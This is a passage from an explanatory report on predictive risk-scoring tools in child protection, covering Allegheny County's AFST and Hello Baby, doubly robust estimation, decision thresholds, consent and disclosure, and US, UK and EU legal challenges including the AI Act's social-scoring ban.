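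Real data are harder to use because the families left alone may differ from the rest. When Coston and colleagues tested such models on Allegheny's hotline records, they used a method called doubly robust estimation to judge how well each one predicted. For each family, it combines two estimates:

m + (1 − D) ÷ (1 − p) × (Y − m)

Here m is the family's estimated chance of a new report if the agency does not investigate, and p is its estimated chance of being investigated. D is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if not. Y is 1 if there was a new report and 0 if not. For an investigated family, the second part of the formula is zero, which leaves m. For a family that was not investigated, the formula adds a correction. The correction is larger if the agency usually investigates such families, because each one that was not investigated has to represent many that were.

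For the families with an addiction record, m is 0.4 and p is 0.8. The 80 investigated families each get a value of 0.4. Of the 20 families who were not investigated, the eight who were reported again each get 3.4, and the 12 with no new report each get −1.6. These values make no sense for a single family, but their average across all 100 families is 0.4. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right as long as either m or p is correct.

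The method fails if screeners acted on information missing from the data, such as the fear in a caller's voice. It also requires that the agency did not investigate some families of every type. If the agency investigates every report about a baby with a broken arm, no method can estimate from its records what would happen to such babies without an investigation.

Coston and colleagues found that correcting a model to equalise errors between groups on recorded outcomes can make errors more unequal on the outcomes that would have occurred without intervention. Barmomanesh's constraints used recorded outcomes, so the fairness they achieved might not hold for outcomes without intervention.

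This remedy may also raise the scores of poor families. If an investigation brings a poor family food, childcare or treatment that a richer family could have bought, the help prevents more harm in the poor family, and a standard model underestimates the danger the family would have faced without it.

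## Rules on use, disclosure and legal challenge

An agency can also leave its model unchanged and restrict how staff use the scores. Staff can use the same score to offer a family help, to double-check an open case or to start an investigation, and a wrong score does much more harm in some of these uses than in others.

### What a score can justify

Let p be the chance that a child is in danger, B the good that acting does if the child is in danger, and C the harm it does if the child is not. On average, acting does more good than harm when

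p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that any action the agency takes is worth 10 points if a child is in danger. This number and the harm figures below are invented. The model gives a family a risk of 40%, but the family's poverty has inflated the score and the true risk is 20%.

| Use of the score | Harm of a false alarm (C) | Lowest risk that justifies acting | Justified at 40%? | Justified at 20%? |
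|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering voluntary help | 0.5 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing an open investigation | 1 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Starting an investigation | 5 | 33% | Yes | No |

The inflated score leads to the wrong decision only when staff use it to start an investigation. A model that is too biased for screening hotline calls could therefore still be acceptable for choosing whom to offer nurse visits.

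Families can turn down an offer, so offers will protect fewer children than in the example. In New York, a review can lead to more interviews or a call to the agency's lawyers, so it may do a family more harm than the table shows. The size of B and C is also a moral judgement, and a parent who has been through an investigation may set C much higher than an official would.

### Scoring only after a call

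Dare and Gambrill, the ethicists who reviewed the AFST, argued that the hotline call justified using a family's records without its consent. In their review, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they added that the county looks at fewer families by waiting for a call. They applied the same reasoning to relatives and other adults named in a report, but wanted rules on how staff could use those people's records.

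In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that consent was not a relevant concern because the county already owned the data and its screeners could already see it. This shows that the county had access to the records, but it does not answer the ethicists' point that people who need essential services may have had no real choice about handing over their data.

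A call reporting maltreatment is also a weak reason to look into a family. Anyone can make one, including an angry former partner, and before the county adopted the tool, it screened out just over half of the reports it was not required to investigate.

Dare and Gambrill's other main argument was that the county should judge the AFST against unaided screeners, who make mistakes and hold prejudices, rather than against perfection. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available. But a tool that predicts placement more accurately will also reproduce any bias in caseworkers' removal decisions more closely.

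They did take biased data seriously, and compared the AFST with predictive policing. If police stop young Black men too often, a model trained on those stops will recommend more stops of young Black men. They thought child protection was different because a high score leads to help and to a home visit, which can reveal the family's actual risk. They cited some evidence for this. At the time, staff had to make a preliminary check, called a field screen, before screening out a report involving a child under seven. Screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children than white children when the check was compulsory, but more inclined to screen in Black children when it was not.

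This suggests that looking more closely can correct a bias, but a field screen comes before the decision to investigate, while a high AFST score makes a full investigation the default. When the county launched the tool, it also lowered the age for compulsory field screens to three, though it let staff order one for any child. The comparison with policing is also closer than Dare and Gambrill allowed. The AFST predicts placement, which usually begins with an investigation, so acting on a high score can help cause the placement it predicts.

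The ethicists approved the tool on the condition that the response to a high score be supportive rather than punitive, and as unintrusive as possible. They also wanted the county to train its staff and provide effective services, since identifying risk more accurately is of little use if families don't then get help that works. The county promised that the score would "never override the workers' clinical judgment". The high-risk protocol weakens that promise, because a screener who thinks an investigation is unnecessary needs a supervisor to agree.

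### When an offer of help brings scrutiny

Hello Baby, the county's programme for newborns, offers voluntary help, but the county scores families whom nobody has reported. By Dare and Gambrill's reasoning, the county has no justification for scoring those families without their consent.

The county's answer was an opt-out, described in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Hospital staff give parents a handout explaining the programme and how to opt out, and the county explains it again by post. Families who do nothing are scored, though they can still refuse the services. Refusing does not affect a child-protection case, and parents who opt out of scoring can still get the most intensive help through a doctor or community group. The opt-out respects a parent's choice only if she reads the handout or the mailing in the days after giving birth.

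Michael Veale of University College London, one of the programme's two outside reviewers, asked the county to promise to use the scores only for voluntary help. The county agreed never to use them to decide whether to investigate, and also decided to keep them from the staff who provide services. It conceded that a caseworker might guess a family's risk from the services the family receives, but thought such guesses would be less reliable because families can also enter the programme by other routes.

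Veale also warned that the programme could generate more data about the families it singled out, exposing them to more surveillance. The county called this a valid concern and said it was considering leaving prevention services out of its data. It added that any surveillance effects were "empirically trivial", citing the study by Drake and colleagues. That study counted repeat reports by people who work with families. Veale's worry was closer to what happens when a record of having accepted help becomes a predictor in a later model. The study did not examine this, but leaving those records out would address it directly.

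When Veale asked the county for a binding public pledge not to expand the system's purposes without a clear process, the county referred the question to a local task force on algorithms. A later administration could therefore change the policy fairly easily, and the scores would still be in the county's analytics database.

### What families and the public can find out

New York City requires its agencies to list their automated tools in yearly reports. The first report contained 16 entries citywide, and the child-protection agency, ACS, described its tool only briefly, according to The Markup. In 2023 the state comptroller concluded that the city "does not have an effective AI governance framework".

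Parents' lawyers learn even less. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS, said the agency discloses nothing in individual cases that would even suggest it used such a tool.

Two bills, both still proposals in May 2025, would go further. One, from city council member Jennifer Gutiérrez, would have outside teams oversee how agencies introduce automated tools. The other, a state bill called the Digital Fairness Act, would require a civil-rights audit before an agency uses such a tool. It would also require agencies to tell people when a tool has been used on them and let them contest the decision.

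Publishing a model's variables and weights helps researchers more than parents, because they would mean little to most families. Allegheny County has published the variables in its Hello Baby model and offers the weights on request. Veale recommended giving each family an explanation it could understand, and the county began testing wording meant for parents. The county also has a website where clients can look up their own service records.

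The county could give parents a useful explanation without mentioning weights by recalculating the family's score with one set of records removed. It could tell them, for example, that without two reports from eight years ago their score would have been 15 instead of 18. This avoids the problem of overlapping variables because it shows the combined effect of every variable the old reports changed.

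A right to correct mistaken records would help some families, such as one whose file contains a stranger's jail term. It would not help Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother who told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing either time. She blames an ex-boyfriend for one report and a business partner for the other. The records of both investigations are accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She would need a right to add context, or a rule against counting unfounded reports.

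Timing limits what any appeal can achieve. Allegheny's screeners usually have a score within hours of a call, before the parents know about the call. Warning the parents first could also put a child in danger. A parent could realistically challenge the score only after the investigation had started. The challenge might still affect how the agency treats the next report.

There is also a case for secrecy. Dare and Gambrill wanted only trained staff with a clear need to see the scores, because a label such as "high-risk" can prejudice anyone who reads it. A judge who saw a score of 20 might give it more weight than it deserved. That is a reason to keep the score from the judge, but the agency could still give it to the parents' lawyer.

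Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa social-work researcher and former maltreatment investigator, argues that families should help decide how agencies use these systems, learn why a system flagged them and be able to contest decisions. According to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), she also wants agencies to use the technology to find housing and childcare for families instead of watching them more closely. Her study proposes principles but does not test whether giving parents a say changes a model. Parents would have real influence only if an agency consulted them before it chose the variables and had to answer their objections.

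### Why poverty is hard to challenge in court

Discrimination law protects people on listed grounds, and poverty is rarely one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined in 1973 to give poverty the same constitutional protection as race. Courts usually uphold a rule that burdens poor people if the government had a rational reason for it, such as protecting children.

A challenge based on race has a stronger legal basis but is hard to win. A constitutional claim requires proof that officials intended to discriminate, which is difficult to show when developers deliberately left race out of the model. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and regulations under it have covered policies with unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations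 over unequal effects, so enforcement depends on the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority.

Disability law offers a better route for a legal challenge, which is partly why the complaints to the Justice Department about the AFST were based on disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets individuals sue public bodies, and its regulations forbid methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect. A disabled parent could use the Act to challenge a variable for SSI disability benefits, but no equivalent law lets a poor parent without a disability challenge a variable for food stamps, even if that variable raises the parent's score by more.

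Britain's Equality Act 2010 has the same gap. Its nine protected characteristics include race, disability and sex, but not poverty. The Act does ban indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one race, for instance, at a particular disadvantage and the public body cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Whether using benefit records is proportionate would depend partly on how much they add to a model. They added little accuracy in Barmomanesh's New Zealand data, and an agency with a similar result might struggle to show that it needed them.

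British public bodies must also consider equality before they adopt a policy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check properly whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council that bought a risk model without testing it for bias could face the same criticism.

The Equality Act separately requires public bodies to consider, when making strategic decisions, how to reduce the unequal outcomes that socio-economic disadvantage causes. This duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021. Earlier governments never brought it into force in England, and Labour promised to do so before it won the 2024 election. A decision to score families by deprivation looks like the kind of strategic decision the duty covers. However, the duty only requires a public body to consider the inequality, and a parent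 cannot claim damages for a breach.

The European Convention on Human Rights is broader. It bans discrimination on grounds including social origin, property and "other status", though people can rely on this ban only in connection with another right, such as respect for family life. Privacy law can help where discrimination law does not. The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI to link official records and flag possible welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

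### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data on health and ethnicity but not to data on income. Some of its general rules still help poor families. For example, an agency that collects data to pay a benefit needs a legal basis to reuse it for an incompatible purpose, such as predicting maltreatment. A national law can supply that basis.

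The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. This restriction may apply even if a person makes every decision, as child-protection agencies usually say is the case. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a European version of Allegheny's protocol, in which a high score makes an investigation the default, would be more open to challenge than Douglas County's system, where teams could ignore the score.

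### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence and places extra duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list does not mention child protection. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them.

A tool like Hello Baby seems to fit this entry because it determines which families may receive a public service. A hotline tool fits less well, since few people would call an investigation a service they are eligible for. Read literally, the Act would therefore regulate offering help more strictly than starting an investigation. A regulator could avoid this odd result by treating all child protection as an essential service, but the wording is unclear on this point.

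Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement would have no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) reports.

Agencies using a listed system will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, assign trained people to oversee it and inform the people it affects. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help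 developers who need ethnicity data to check whether other records act as proxies for ethnicity.

The ban on "social scoring" has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that takes place in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

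The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include a child-protection system among their examples of banned systems. In the example, a public agency profiles families to find children at risk, using parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in many areas of life. It inspects families with high scores and removes children even for minor lapses, such as a parent's traffic fines or occasional missed doctor's appointments.

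The removals make this an extreme case, and the Commission says that the ban does not cover lawful evaluations with a specific, legitimate purpose and proportionate consequences. A model that only helped staff to choose which reports to investigate might well be lawful. But several parts of the Commission's interpretation would count against it:

- Personal characteristics include income, address, health and family situation.
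- Singling someone out for an extra inspection can be unfavourable treatment, even if it does no particular harm.
- The ban can apply when a person makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

The Commission adds that the ban can cover unfair treatment that discrimination law misses, since that law protects only certain groups. This makes the ban one of the few rules that could protect parents from unfair treatment for being poor, even without evidence of a disadvantage linked to race or disability. Courts have the final say on what the ban means and may read it more narrowly than the Commission.

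### Decisions to stop or continue

Four governments have given notably different reasons for dropping or keeping their tools.

| Place | Planned or actual use | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2015 | Scoring newborns in a study | Stopped before it began | Officials would have watched children at risk without helping them |
| California, 2019 | Ranking hotline calls | Ended after a three-year pilot | It would not make children safer and might increase racial bias |
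| Oregon, 2022 | Screening hotline calls | Dropped after about four years | To reduce disparities in investigations |
| Los Angeles County, 2024 | Directing supervision of open investigations | Adopted after a pilot | No increase in racial bias |

New Zealand's minister for social development, Anne Tolley, stopped a study that would have scored newborns' risk of maltreatment and then followed them to see whether the predictions came true. She wrote on the proposal that the children were "not lab rats". Her objection to the study's design would have applied equally to a model without benefit records, so her decision is weak evidence that the government thought using such records was unfair.

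PBS reported that Oregon's officials gave their reason in an email to staff. A spokesman added that the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, which was based on a Structured Decision Making checklist. The state did not publish evidence that the checklist was fairer to poor or Black families.

California and Los Angeles County set different standards. According to The Markup, California's report assessed whether the tool would make children safer and concluded that it would not. Los Angeles reported that its tool had not increased racial bias, but a tool could meet that standard without reducing existing bias. The lower standard is easier to defend in Los Angeles because the county scores only families already under investigation, so a high score cannot start an investigation. None of the four governments gave the treatment of poor families as the main reason for its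 decision.

### Federal support in the United States

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on foster care, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*. It requires the government to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children, and direct federal money. That passage does not mention scoring families reported to a hotline.

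The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) has interpreted its task more broadly. In March 2026, it listed hotline screening first among the models' uses. When it opened its $6 million grant competition in May, it argued that the tools could also keep families together by identifying low-risk cases that agencies could safely divert (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Alex Adams, the agency's head, told StateScoop that every project it funds focuses on "decision support, not decision making". He also said states need not wait for another grant, because the federal government will pay half of certain costs for any state that adopts a model.

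Under the grant terms, agencies should involve families in designing and overseeing the tools, and consider when staff may override a score. ACF's list of activities does not include telling parents their score or giving them a way to challenge it. The terms also forbid spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law allows. An agency might reasonably worry that this rules out an audit of racial bias, although ACF says it wants decisions free of bias. The ban seems less likely to cover a comparison of errors between families who receive food stamps and families who do not.

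In June 2026 FREOPP, the think tank that favours the models, made a broader case for them. It argued that agencies often hold the warning signs before a child dies, but scattered across old reports and separate databases, and that a model can bring them together in time for someone to act. In its view, critics underestimate the harm of continuing to rely on hurried staff and partial records. Dare and Gambrill make the same comparative argument, and the Colorado trial gives it some support.

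FREOPP's finding that the AFST is associated with a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths is weaker evidence, because such cases are rare. The tool's developers had found only 21 in about five years of data. If FREOPP counted similar cases, a 23% fall would be about one child a year, and chance could easily produce a change of that size.

The think tank FREOPP also proposes safeguards, including independent reviews, public reporting and regular checks for bias. Many states delete old reports or restrict access to them, but FREOPP wants agencies to keep even screened-out reports for internal analysis. This could help staff notice a child whom several callers had worried about over the years. However, it would conflict with reforms that would help families with long records, and a malicious call could count against a parent for as long as she had children at home.
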